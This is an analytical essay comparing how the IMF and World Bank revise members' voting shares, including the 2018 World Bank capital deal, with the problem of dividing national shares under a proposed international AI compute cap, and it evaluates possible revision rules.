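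Development aid has many competing suppliers because a government, a charity or a bank can build a road or a clinic without belonging to any worldwide organisation. In a financial crisis, governments gain more from having a single institution, which can monitor every economy, raise a lot of money at short notice, and take political responsibility for harsh conditions that a neighbouring government would hesitate to impose. Lipscy therefore expects voting shares in the World Bank to change faster than those in the IMF.

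Lipscy (2015), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, tested this by comparing the IMF and the World Bank. They have the same members and, in his account, the same internal rules, so he attributes differences in bargaining outcomes to the work each institution does. He found that the outcomes had diverged sharply, as his theory predicts. His case study of Japan also supports the theory. Japan made the same demands at both institutions but got what it wanted much sooner at the World Bank. It became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but did not reach joint second place in the IMF until the Ninth Review took effect in 1992.

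Lipscy also compared the G7 countries' IMF votes with their shares of world GDP. More than half a century after the Second World War, Germany, Italy and Japan still had fewer votes relative to the size of their economies than the wartime Allies did. This shows how long an early distribution of votes can last, but it doesn't show that a lack of competition preserved it.

The main weakness in the comparison is that the two institutions' rules differ. The World Bank needs only 75 percent of the votes, not the IMF's 85, to issue new shares in its main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), so the United States can't block them without allies. This lower threshold may explain some of the Bank's greater flexibility.

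When the IBRD issues new shares, its Articles of Agreement give each member the right to buy enough of them to keep its proportion of the total. IMF members have no such right. *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) describes the IBRD right as a serious obstacle to reform. Any IBRD member willing to pay can avoid dilution, so realignment depends on overrepresented members choosing not to use the right.

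China's votes don't fit Lipscy's prediction very well either. China has 6.08 percent of the votes at the IMF but got only 5.71 percent at the IBRD in the Bank's latest realignment, in 2018. Japan and India, however, have larger shares at the Bank. The theory concerns the speed of change, so one comparison of shares doesn't refute it, but the difference between the institutions is less consistent than Japan's experience suggests.

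Wang and Sampson argue that having alternatives helps but is not enough. In their account, China succeeded most when it first pressed for change inside a bank and then used or created other institutions. It got further with its complaints about lending than with those about votes because, they argue, one member's gain in voting share is always another's loss, whereas a bank can lend more for infrastructure without taking anything from a particular member. However, they compare only a few issues, and those China pressed hardest inside the banks may also have been the easiest to win.

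Under a compute treaty, too, a state's threat to leave would carry more weight if it could easily get computing power elsewhere.

### The World Bank's 2018 bargain

In October 2017 the United States rejected the World Bank's request for more capital. The Trump administration thought the Bank lent too much to countries that could borrow elsewhere, especially China. Six months later the administration supported a capital increase that also raised China's voting share. Brookings reported that this surprised many observers.

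The package announced on 21 April 2018 included $7.5 billion of paid-in capital for the IBRD and $5.5 billion for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in private companies (World Bank 2018). Members also promised the IBRD $52.6 billion of callable capital, which they would pay only if the IBRD needed it to avoid defaulting on its debts.

Part of the IBRD increase was equiproportional and part was selective. Vestergaard and Wade give the resulting shares of IBRD votes:

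| Member or group | Before 2008 (%) | After 2010 reform (%) | After 2018 reform (%) | Total change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.78 | 4.45 | 5.71 | +2.93 |
| Brazil | 2.07 | 2.25 | 2.25 | +0.18 |
| India | 2.78 | 2.93 | 2.93 | +0.15 |
| Germany | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.07 | −0.41 |
| United States | 16.34 | 15.98 | 15.87 | −0.47 |
| Japan | 7.84 | 6.89 | 6.83 | −1.01 |
| Developing and transition countries | 42.60 | 47.19 | 47.40 | +4.80 |

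In 2018 China gained 1.26 percentage points, and no other country gained as much as 0.04. Developing and transition countries as a group had slipped to 46.9 percent by then because some had not bought the shares allotted to them in 2010, so the new agreement gave the group half a point. China gained more than that, so the rest of the group together lost about three-quarters of a point.

In return, the United States got changes in lending. The World Bank's *Sustainable Financing for Sustainable Development* (2018) set a target that, by 2030, the IBRD would make 70 percent of its non-crisis loans to countries below a certain income level. Once a country is above that level, the Bank begins discussing whether it still needs loans, and the Bank promised to hold those discussions more systematically. Richer borrowers would also pay more for long loans. Steven Mnuchin, then US Treasury Secretary,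 called the deal a "package transaction", according to TRT World.

China would therefore gain votes in the World Bank, but the Bank would lend it less and charge it more for loans. China's vice finance minister, Zhu Guangyao, supported the capital increase but objected to the new pricing and to the pressure to stop borrowing. The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said no middle-income country was happy about paying more, but these countries had agreed because the Bank would have more to lend.

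### What made the trade possible

The United States cared most about where the loans went, and China about capital and votes. China also had plenty of other ways to finance its development, and Wang and Sampson note that World Bank money had become less attractive to Chinese borrowers since the early 2000s. These alternatives may have helped the deal by making it easier for China to accept less lending, which is different from the threat to leave that Lipscy describes.

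The extra capital also softened the lending changes, because countries above the income threshold would get more money as a group even though their share of the loans would shrink. The World Bank estimated that, between 2019 and 2030, it could lend these countries 45 percent more than it could without the package, and countries below the threshold 70 percent more.

Vestergaard and Wade count 92 countries that lost voting share at the World Bank, but none lost more than 5 percent of the share it had. Another 68 kept the same voting share. Many poor countries have little incentive to buy IBRD shares because, unlike IMF quotas, the shares don't affect how much a country can borrow. China took about 97 percent of the shares that other members left unclaimed.

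Finally, the agreement did not change the top two places. China remained behind Japan, and one person told Vestergaard and Wade that Japan "would rather sink to the bottom of the sea" than let China overtake it. The United States kept more than 15 percent of the votes and so could still block amendments to the Bank's Articles.

The United States guarded its veto more carefully at the IFC. Capital increases there needed 80 percent of the votes, and the proposed one would cut the American share from 20.99 to 16.39 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2018 World Bank Capital Increase Proposal* (2018). The administration said it would vote for the package only if members raised the threshold to 85 percent, so that the United States could still block later increases. IMF members had made the same change decades earlier, when the American share there was declining.

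It is hard to find evidence that competition from the AIIB persuaded the United States. Vestergaard and Wade note that the Bank's 2015 review of shareholdings mentioned new development institutions as a complication. Mnuchin gave the lending reforms as his reason. Fear of losing influence to Chinese lenders may have played some part, especially for other governments, but the bargain can be explained without it.

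Voting shares at the World Bank depend partly on contributions to its fund for the poorest countries. China had given that fund relatively little, and some countries that lost votes thought it should have given more. Devex reported that a director named Heemskerk expected it to be harder to persuade the Dutch government to contribute again after the Dutch share fell. The United States said it expected the countries that gained most to do more for the poorest.

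The Bank hasn't managed another realignment since. In its 2020 review, constituencies with just over 20 percent of the votes wanted to work on further changes, while those with more than half wanted to end the review without any. Opponents argued that it was too soon after 2018, and the pandemic made negotiation difficult. Vestergaard and Wade also think the United States had become determined to prevent more than a marginal increase for China.

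The next review ended the same way, although haste and fatigue were less likely explanations. The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) found that 45 of the IBRD's 189 members were underrepresented under the Bank's formula. Staff presented 17 simulations, including one that raised basic votes from 5.55 to 8 percent of the total. Neither new shares nor more basic votes had enough support, so members approved a few smaller measures, such as more training and research staff for directors' offices, and began preparing for the 2030 review.

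This doesn't fit Lipscy's theory well, because China had far more alternatives in 2026 than in 2010, when it gained more votes at the Bank. The theory assumes that an institution's other members want to keep a dissatisfied member involved. If the United States is content for China to put its money elsewhere, a Chinese threat to do so won't win it many votes.

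## Where does the comparison with a compute cap hold, and where does it fail?

Published proposals for limiting AI compute mostly cap the size of a single training run. Such a limit is the same for everyone, so countries have nothing to divide. National shares matter only if a treaty also limits total compute, and then the signatories face much the same problem as IMF members in dividing the total.

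### What the proposals would limit

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a short draft treaty modelled partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) outlines an international agency for AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which is a full draft with commentary. They are the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The table gives training limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs.

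| Proposal | Limit | Who decides | How the limit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No AI system above 10^24 FLOP, regulation above 10^21 | The parties, later an international agency | The parties review it at least once a year, and the agency would later adjust it |
| *Keep the Future Human* | A computation limit with legal force in each signatory | An international agency, in discussion with the signatories | The agency can lower it, for example when algorithms improve |
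| Scher and colleagues | No training run above 10^24 FLOP, prior approval above 10^22 | A council of the United States and China, by consensus | A technical body proposes changes, and either country can veto them |

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

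The institute's draft gives the two largest holders more power than the United States has at the IMF. The council starts with two members, and each can block any decision. Amendments take effect once the council agrees. Other parties can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

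The same draft also comes close to a cap on the total. It lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that owners can replace old chips and expand modestly but not stockpile. The clause doesn't say which countries would get the chips. Sales between parties would have a presumption of approval, so the richest buyers would likely get most of them. Governments that got few would probably soon ask for a guaranteed share.

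### No cap in force

No international compute cap appears to be in force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive who had proposed a slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be unachievable.

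The two governments have been discussing more modest measures. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that they were working on ways to warn each other of AI incidents, but the emergency mechanism they discussed in September wasn't operating yet. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

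The United States restricts other countries' access to chips unilaterally. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* describes a planned rule that would require export licences for chips going to foreign data centres that could serve Chinese companies. The rule would apply above a capacity of roughly 750 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. It would also repeal the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set ceilings on chip exports to most countries. Those ceilings were probably the closest any government has come to setting national compute shares, though the countries they covered had no vote on them.

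No published work seems to apply the IMF's quota record to dividing a compute cap, although a thorough search might find some. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, lists as future work the closely related question of how to balance global representation with the interests of the leading AI nations.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* includes the IMF, but it is a rough survey that relies heavily on conversations with language models. Intelsat, formerly an intergovernmental satellite organisation, may be a closer model in one respect, because it weighted votes by how much each member used the satellites, whereas the IMF's formula uses general economic statistics. At first, substantive decisions at Intelsat needed the American vote plus another 8.5 to 12.5 percent. A later agreement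 required two-thirds.

### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the newest estimate, found in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI chips through customs records and production data. The table compares this estimate with other measures.

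| Measure | United States (%) | China (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by destination since 2022 | 72 | about 10 |
| Performance of known chip clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75 | 15 |
| Chips by owner, measured in power consumption | – | about 11 |
| Projection for 2031 | about 69 | about 15 |

The second row is an older Epoch AI estimate. The last two rows come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which takes China's present share from Epoch's data on chip owners and assumes that it will rise to 15 percent. The forecast puts Europe's share at around 5 percent in 2031.

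All these figures are uncertain, particularly those for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because much of the country's computing infrastructure is hard to observe.

### Where the likeness holds

Both systems have a few dominant members, but compute is far more concentrated. The two largest IMF quotas, held by the United States and Japan, make up 24 percent of the total, while the United States and China have about 82 percent of AI compute. This concentration could make a first agreement simpler, because two governments could settle most of it, but it would also leave everyone else with very little influence over a revision.

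Compute shares wouldn't have to carry votes, and it would be awkward if they did. If each country's votes equalled its present share of compute and any change needed 85 percent of the vote, the United States could block any change by itself. China could not, because the other countries would hold 90 percent of the votes. Even with the 15 percent share projected for 2031, it would fall just short of a veto. China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty with these rules.

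The institute's draft gives each of the two countries a veto regardless of how many chips it has. Unlike at the IMF, the United States could give up part of its share without endangering its veto, which would make smaller shares easier to accept. The two vetoes would still make it harder to agree on anything.

Countries' relative weights shift in both cases, though they can shift much faster for compute. Stanford's institute for AI research, HAI (2026), put world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s and found that it had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If that continued for five years, the chips that existed at the start would make up about a quarter of 1 percent of the total at the end. More recently, Epoch AI found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

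A cap would stop most of that growth, but countries' ability to make and use chips would continue to change. It isn't clear whether China's share would rise or fall. Europe 2031 projects that it will rise, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Shares that looked reasonable when governments signed could soon be out of date, so the treaty would need revisions more often than IMF quotas do, and bargaining that often would make each revision harder.

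National ratification could also delay a revision. Miotti's treaty requires ratification, whereas amendments under the institute's draft take effect as soon as the council agrees. In principle, the institute's approach prevents a repeat of the five years that Congress took to approve the 2010 quota reform. But the US Senate might reject a treaty that let an administration accept new limits without asking the Senate again. Scher and colleagues recognise that governments would also need domestic laws to bind their companies, and point out that Congress amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

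A compute revision might face stronger opposition in Congress than a quota revision does. The money for an IMF quota comes from the Treasury, but AI chips mostly belong to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A smaller American share would reduce what these companies could own or use, and they could afford extensive lobbying. They might also demand compensation, since the US Constitution requires it when the government takes private property for public use.

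### A total that cannot grow

IMF quota shares, like shares of a fixed compute cap, always add up to 100 percent, so one country can gain share only if another loses it. GlobalCapital's *West keeping grip on IMF risks global ‘fragmentation’* calls the contest for influence "a zero sum game". But IMF members can raise total quotas, so a country can lose share while its own quota grows, as Belgium did in the 2010 reform.

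A fixed cap makes revision considerably harder, because raising one country's share means others must give up actual computing power. Suppose the cap stood at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and the signatories agreed to raise China's share from 10 to 15 percent, with everyone else losing in proportion. The American share would fall from 72 to 68 percent, a loss of roughly 680,000 H100-equivalents. That hardware would cost about $21 billion at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 chips. If the signatories could instead raise the cap by 5.9 percent, China could reach 15 percent without anyone else giving up chips, but that would weaken the limit.

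Replacing old chips could make the loss easier to bear. AI chips typically last only a few years, so their owners would have to keep buying new ones even if the total stayed the same. If chips lasted four years, the United States could absorb the loss by skipping less than three months' worth of replacements, and nobody would need to hand over working chips. A limit on annual production would give negotiators new chips to distribute each year, somewhat like the quota increase distributed in an IMF review.

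A larger problem is that the cap might have to fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year, which would be a factor of 243 over five years. Their draft restricts AI research partly to slow this down, but Miotti also expects that the thresholds will have to fall over time.

The IMF's consent rule would work badly for a compute cap that had to shrink. When an IMF member refuses a cut, the others can raise their own quotas instead, but under a falling cap they would have to make deeper cuts. If the cap halved and a country with 10 percent of the old total refused any reduction, it would have 20 percent of the new one, and other countries would probably refuse too.

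Cuts might be easier to agree on if they were the same percentage for every holder, as the IMF's 2023 quota increase was for every member. But that increase offered each member a larger quota, whereas a cut would leave every holder with less, so the precedent gives only weak support for this idea.

### A permission instead of a duty to pay

An IMF member has to pay for a larger quota, which gives some governments a reason not to want one. The IMF also needs the money, so China can use its loans to the IMF as an argument for more votes.

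A compute share is a permission to own or use chips. If it costs nothing, every government has reason to ask for more, even one with no data centres, because it might later use the permission, trade it or keep it from a rival. Governments would therefore be less willing to give up shares than IMF members are to give up quota shares. A country seeking a larger share would also have less to offer, because the treaty would depend mainly on its restraint and not on its money.

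Revising national shares of a compute cap would avoid some of the arguments that delayed the 2010 IMF quota reform. Congress wouldn't have to transfer billions of dollars to an international body or argue about how to record the cost. A country could also give up permissions it had no means of using, which would be less painful than shutting down chips. This would help smaller holders most, since the United States would presumably be using nearly all of its share.

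The signatories could charge governments more for larger compute shares. Under the institute's draft, council members pay for inspections and other regular work on a scale that the council sets. If those contributions rose with compute shares, governments would have some reason to ask for smaller shares. But inspections would probably cost very little compared with the value of the chips, so the effect would be small unless the signatories charged much more than the system needed to run.

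### Buying chips to win a larger share

If a treaty set each country's share of a compute cap by how many chips it had on a certain date, governments would have reason to buy as many as possible beforehand. IMF quota reviews have less of this problem, because a government can't do much to inflate its GDP before a review.

A country with 1 percent of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would need about 175,000 more to double its share, costing around $5.5 billion at the 2025 price, plus buildings and electricity. Many governments could afford that, while doubling a country's share of world GDP would take decades, if it happened at all. A formula based on installed chips would therefore give all its weight to something governments can buy. The IMF formula has a smaller version of this problem, because its reserves variable has a weight of only 5 percent.

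The buying could start as soon as negotiators mentioned the rule, and it would add to the stock of chips that the treaty was meant to limit. No state is known to have done this, but there has been no such treaty to prepare for. Still, the risk makes the first distribution harder to negotiate. Governments could reduce it by counting chips as of a date before the talks began, but countries that had started building late would object.

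Once a cap was working, countries could no longer install more chips than they were allowed, so a new count of chips would mostly reproduce the old shares and give little indication of which countries needed more. Negotiators would have to use something else, perhaps GDP, population or electricity supply, and would then face the same arguments as the IMF over which indicators to include and how to weight them.

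Countries negotiating a compute cap would also have to decide which chips count toward each country's share. A data centre that an American company owns in Malaysia could count toward either country's share, and a Chinese company might be renting its chips. The choice between location, ownership and use could matter as much as the IMF's choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity to measure GDP. Epoch AI's count of chips by owner leaves out smuggled chips.

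That omission could be large. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese AI compute. If a count missed that third, a true share of 10 percent would look like about 7 percent. The United States would object to giving China a larger share for chips obtained in breach of American export controls, but China would have little reason to declare those chips if they didn't raise its share. IMF members also argue about statistics, but a country's GDP is seldom secret. Inspections would help. The institute's draft requires each party to register its chip clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. Until inspectors had done that work, any reluctant holder could use disputed figures as an excuse to delay.

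### When leaving endangers the others

A major AI power that left a compute cap could resume building the systems that the treaty was meant to prevent, whereas a country that left the IMF would deprive the other members of some money and the IMF of some authority. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused without China, it would take only around six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it would probably last a couple of years.

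A dissatisfied member of a compute treaty could therefore make a much more serious threat than China can at the IMF. Under Lipscy's theory of outside options, this should make the other members more willing to offer it a larger share. But the largest holder could use the same threat to keep what it has. If the United States said it would leave rather than accept a cut, the other signatories might well decide that an unfair cap was better than none.

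Not every country could carry out the threat. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. If the countries that control these supplies stayed in the treaty, a member that left would struggle to expand its compute. Huawei's dependence on foreign memory suggests that China would have this problem, although it would keep the chips it already had. The United States would be in a stronger position because it already has so many chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands have little compute of their own, but their control of these supplies could give them bargaining power that a count of installed chips would not measure.

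The institute's draft is meant to make withdrawal safe for the other parties. A departing state must give 12 months' notice, then remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or put them permanently out of use. It would remain subject to "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. If the other parties could enforce these terms, few states would threaten to leave.

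That would probably be good for safety, but it would make shares harder to revise. An underrepresented state could not credibly threaten to leave, and it would have no vote unless it sat on the council. The United States and China could keep the original distribution for as long as it suited them both. But states strong enough to resist enforcement could still credibly threaten to leave, so China might win concessions that India or Brazil could not.

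## Which revision rules could work when the largest holders can block?

Suppose four parties share a cap of 100 units of computing power. A has 60 units, B has 20, C has 12 and D has 8. Some years after they sign, an indicator that all four accepted gives A 45, B 32, C 14 and D 9. A has 15 units more than the indicator gives it, while B is 12 short, C is 2 short and D is 1 short.

The parties could vote on a revision, adjust shares automatically, raise the cap, or let the old shares expire. The table shows the results after one review under the automatic rule and under a larger cap.

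| Party | Share now (%) | Indicator (%) | One-fifth of each gap closed (%) | Cap raised by 10 units (% of new cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 45 | 57.0 | 54.5 |
| B | 20 | 32 | 22.4 | 25.5 |
| C | 12 | 14 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

### A vote on every revision

If votes follow compute shares and a revision needs 85 percent, A can block it alone because the other three have 40 percent of the votes. B can also block it alone because the others have 80 percent. C and D can block it only together. B is unlikely to reject a larger share for itself, although it might hold out for more, so a revision depends mainly on A voting to reduce its own share. In the IMF's Fifteenth Review, the United States stopped a redistribution that most members supported, according to Bretton Woods Project's *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution* (2019).

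A wouldn't lose any power over later revisions by agreeing to this one. Under an 85 percent threshold, a proposal passes only if A, B and at least one of the others support it, which would still be true if votes moved all the way to 45, 32, 14 and 9. On the Banzhaf index, which Petróczy calculated for IMF members, A and B would each have 37.5 percent of the power before and after the change.

Ordinary decisions, by contrast, need only a simple majority, so A can win them alone with 60 percent of the votes. With 45 percent it would need an ally, and its index would fall from 100 to 50 percent. A would therefore have a reason to keep more than half the votes, much as the United States defends the quota share that gives it a veto. B would gain less power than its 32 percent of the votes suggests. It would have exactly as much power as D with 9 percent, because either of them could give A a majority,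 and the three smaller parties could outvote A only if they all voted together.

### Closing one-fifth of each gap

Under an automatic rule, statisticians recalculate the indicator on a fixed date, and every share moves one-fifth of the way towards it. A falls to 57 units and B rises to 22.4. There is no vote, so no party can block the change. If the indicator then stayed the same, A would have 49.9 units after five reviews and B would have 28.1. If A's indicator instead fell by another 3 points before each review, A's share would fall just as fast and remain 12 points above the indicator after each one.

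Partial adjustment can change shares substantially over time. If the IMF had applied this rule in 2015, 2020 and 2025, China would now have about 9.7 percent of quotas instead of 6.4, assuming its calculated share rose evenly between 2010 and 2020. The rule also dampens odd results. One data update raised Liberia's calculated share by 42 percent, but under the rule only a fifth of that increase would have reached its actual share.

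IMF members have never revised quotas this way. They did accept an amendment (reproduced in an Australian Parliament document) that automatically keeps basic votes at a fixed proportion of all votes. But that rule shifted few votes and most members gained from it, so it is a weak precedent for taking 15 units from A.

The European Central Bank (ECB) is a closer precedent. National central banks own its capital, and every five years it recalculates their shares, giving equal weight to each country's population and GDP. In the adjustment that ECB (2023) announced, 17 central banks gained share, nine lost share and one stayed the same. Italy's share fell from 13.8 to 13.1 percent and Ireland's rose from 1.4 to 1.8 percent. Total capital stayed at €10.8 billion, just as total compute would stay the same under a fixed cap, and the central banks transferred capital among themselves to match the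 new shares. The new shares took effect eleven days after the announcement.

But the stakes were low. Italy's loss was about €78 million of subscribed capital, a small sum for a central bank. Governors' voting turns depend on a separate ranking by GDP and financial sector size. The ECB recalculated that ranking too, but no governor changed group. The countries also belong to the European Union, which has its own courts and gives them many other reasons to stay. A government losing 3 percent of the world's permitted AI compute would have more reason to object.

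An automatic rule could also keep applying a bad formula for decades. The IMF's present formula would reduce sub-Saharan Africa's quota share, and members who wanted to prevent that would have to change the formula, which any large member that gains from it might resist. Parties to a compute treaty could limit this danger by guaranteeing D its 8 units and requiring a new vote on the indicator after, say, fifteen years. They would also have to decide what happens if that vote fails.

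### Raising the cap for the parties that are short

If A refuses to give up any units, the others can gain share only if the cap grows. The Center for Global Development's *IMF Reform Proposals* describes the same constraint at the IMF.

Suppose the parties raise the cap by 10 units and divide the increase among B, C and D in proportion to their gaps. B receives 8 units, C receives 1.33 and D receives 0.67. A keeps its 60 units, which are now 54.5 percent of the new cap of 110. D should have a larger share under the indicator. It gains units, but its share falls because it held 8 percent of the old cap and received only 6.7 percent of the increase.

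D's loss is easy to correct. If the parties measure the gaps against the new cap, B is short by 15.2 units, C by 3.4 and D by 1.9. Dividing the increase in proportion to those gaps gives D 0.93 units and raises its share to 8.1 percent. This correction matters because C and D together can block the increase. GlobalCapital quotes an IMF observer who thinks that other emerging markets have less reason to unite behind a revision when one large country would gain much more than they would. B has the same problem, because it accounts for 12 of the 15 missing units.

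The Fourteenth Review showed that members can agree to realign shares when the total grows. But raising a compute cap weakens the limit the treaty is meant to impose. Lowering A's share to 45 percent without cutting its 60 units would require a cap of 133 units, a third higher than the original.

If the cap had to fall, the parties could use the same method in reverse. If they cut 10 units, all from A, A would have 50 of 90 units, or 55.6 percent. B would rise to 22.2 percent, C to 13.3 and D to 8.9, without anyone installing a new chip. This fits the purpose of the treaty much better, but it takes 10 units from A at once, whereas the automatic rule takes 3. A would probably insist on spreading the cut over several years so that it could meet it by not replacing some old chips.

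### Shares that expire unless renewed

The parties could instead give every share an end date and require a new agreement to renew it. How a deadline affects the bargaining depends entirely on what happens if the parties miss it.

| What applies after the deadline | A | B | C | D | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old shares | 60 | 20 | 12 | 8 | A |
| The indicator | 45 | 32 | 14 | 9 | B, C and D |
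| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | B, C and especially D |
| No permission for anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody directly, though D has least to switch off |
| No cap | – | – | – | – | Whoever can build fastest, probably A |

At the IMF, existing shares stay in force until members agree to change them, so the United States keeps its share however long a review takes. If the shares calculated from the indicator took effect by default instead, B would gain 12 units without having to negotiate, and A would have to offer something in return for a slower change.

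In 2023 the approaching end of the IMF's bilateral loans helped members agree on larger quotas, but not on new shares. The IMF's deadlines for consent have had less effect, because the Executive Board keeps extending them by simple majority. In the four-party treaty, a simple majority would be no safeguard, because A has 60 percent of the votes and could extend its own share indefinitely.

A complete lapse of permissions would put more pressure on everyone, but it's hard to believe that A would switch off 60 units because a meeting had failed. A would more likely keep them running, which would endanger the treaty. A milder rule would let the one-fifth adjustment take effect unless parties with 85 percent of the votes agreed to stop it. A, C and D have only 80 percent, so they couldn't stop it without B, and the high threshold would protect the change instead of the old distribution.

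### Votes that don't follow compute

At the IMF, a country that gives up quota share also gives up votes. In the 2008 reform, the United States took just enough new quota to keep its voting share. If A's votes didn't depend on its compute, it could give up units without risking its majority.

Colodenco and colleagues recommend separating the roles that quotas play. But a separate distribution of votes can also go out of date, and B may see little point in gaining compute if A permanently keeps 60 percent of the votes. The parties could address B's concern by giving each large party a veto over the few decisions that threaten it most and using more equal votes for everything else.

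A double majority, of members as well as weighted votes, is one way to do this. In 2006 an alliance of more than 40 European civil society organisations called for the IMF to adopt one immediately, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Tinkering at the edges of governance reform* (2006). Among the four parties, a double majority would protect the smaller ones from the start, because A would need two of them to pass anything. But B, C and D still couldn't pass a revision against A until its share of the weighted votes fell from 60 percent to below half.

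### A lower threshold for shares than for the cap

The parties might require 85 percent of the votes to raise the cap, since raising it weakens the treaty, and a lower majority to divide it among countries. IMF rules make similar distinctions. Changing the principle for valuing the SDR takes 85 percent of the votes, while changing the method takes 70 percent. Expelling a member takes 85 percent, while suspending its voting rights takes 70 percent.

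For the four parties, a 70 percent threshold would end B's veto but not A's. The others could outvote A only if the threshold were 40 percent or lower, and at that level A could pass anything alone. A lower threshold therefore helps only when combined with separate votes. If A and B had 30 votes each and C and D had 20 each, any party could block alone at 85 percent. At 65 percent, no single party could block, but any two could.

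IMF members have instead raised the threshold for quota changes, from 80 to 85 percent, as the American share fell. The United States later demanded the same change at the International Finance Corporation. A would probably do the same once its veto was in danger. To prevent this, the treaty would need to fix the threshold in a clause that no party could change alone, but A might then refuse to sign it.

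A lower threshold also wouldn't fully separate the division of shares from the size of the cap. A might offer to accept a smaller share only if the cap rose enough to leave it with 60 units. If raising the cap needed 85 percent of the vote, any party that cared about the cap and had enough votes or an ally could block that deal.

### Approval before the revision

The 2010 quota reform waited five years for Congress to authorise it. American law requires this specific authorisation, as Congressional Research Service (2015) explains. The 2009 provision in the U.S. Code authorised one exact amount, which members had already agreed on.

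A's legislature could instead approve a range of shares when it ratified the treaty. If it let the government accept any share between 50 and 60 units, the first four rounds of the one-fifth rule would stay within the range, taking A's share to 57, 54.6, 52.7 and 51.1. With a review every five years, the government wouldn't need to ask the legislature again for almost 25 years.

A later legislature could still repeal the authority, and the US Senate might reject a treaty that gave so much discretion to future presidents. A narrower range, perhaps covering only the first two reviews, would be easier to ratify. Repeal would be harder than the inaction that held up the reform from 2010 to 2015, when Congress left it out of one bill after another. With advance approval, opponents would have to pass a law that openly broke a treaty.

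### Limits on each change

In the Fourteenth Review, members distributed 60 percent of the quota increase by the formula and the rest mostly by GDP. *IMF Quota Share Realignment* (G20 Brazil, 2024) describes how members closed gaps twice as fast for emerging and developing countries as for advanced ones, and limited other countries' losses with a stop-loss rule. It concludes that such exceptions can help gather enough support. The IMF's April 2026 principles do not quantify "excessive change".

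A limit on how much shares can change favours countries whose shares are too large. If A could lose no more than 1 unit per review, it would need at least fifteen reviews to fall to 45. A limit on the gap that remains after each review would balance this. *Why the World Bank's Governance Reform Is Stuck* (Institute for New Economic Thinking, 2025) suggests "misalignment limits" for the World Bank, such as a rule that no country's voting share may differ by more than 20 percent from its calculated share.

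Under that limit, A could have no more than 54 units and B no fewer than 25.6. The one-fifth rule would bring A within the limit at the third review. The parties could keep the annual or five-yearly steps small and still know when the gap would fall within the limit.

Applied to IMF quotas, the same limit would require a share of at least 11.7 percent for China and at most 5.2 percent for Japan. The United States is about 18 percent above its calculated share, which is within the limit, so it could accept the rule without being directly required to give anything up. But China would need another 5.3 percentage points, Japan would supply only 1.3, and the other countries above the limit might not have enough excess to make up the difference.

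### One package or several

Members made every quota increase agreed in 2010 depend on an amendment about the Executive Board, which delayed them all. The four increases of 2006 needed no amendment and took effect within weeks. *Developing countries seek to bypass stalled IMF and World Bank reform* (Bretton Woods Project, 2015) reports that by September 2015 Rakesh Mohan, India's director at the IMF, saw more openness to ad hoc increases for the most underrepresented countries. The US Congress approved the 2010 reforms before the Board adopted any such increases.

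A compute treaty could forbid such ties, so that a new split of the cap would never have to wait for changes to inspections or voting rules. But negotiators also use these ties to get reluctant parties to agree. African governments supported the 2006 increases partly because a second stage would give them more basic votes, and the United States accepted a larger Chinese share at the World Bank in 2018 in return for changes in lending.

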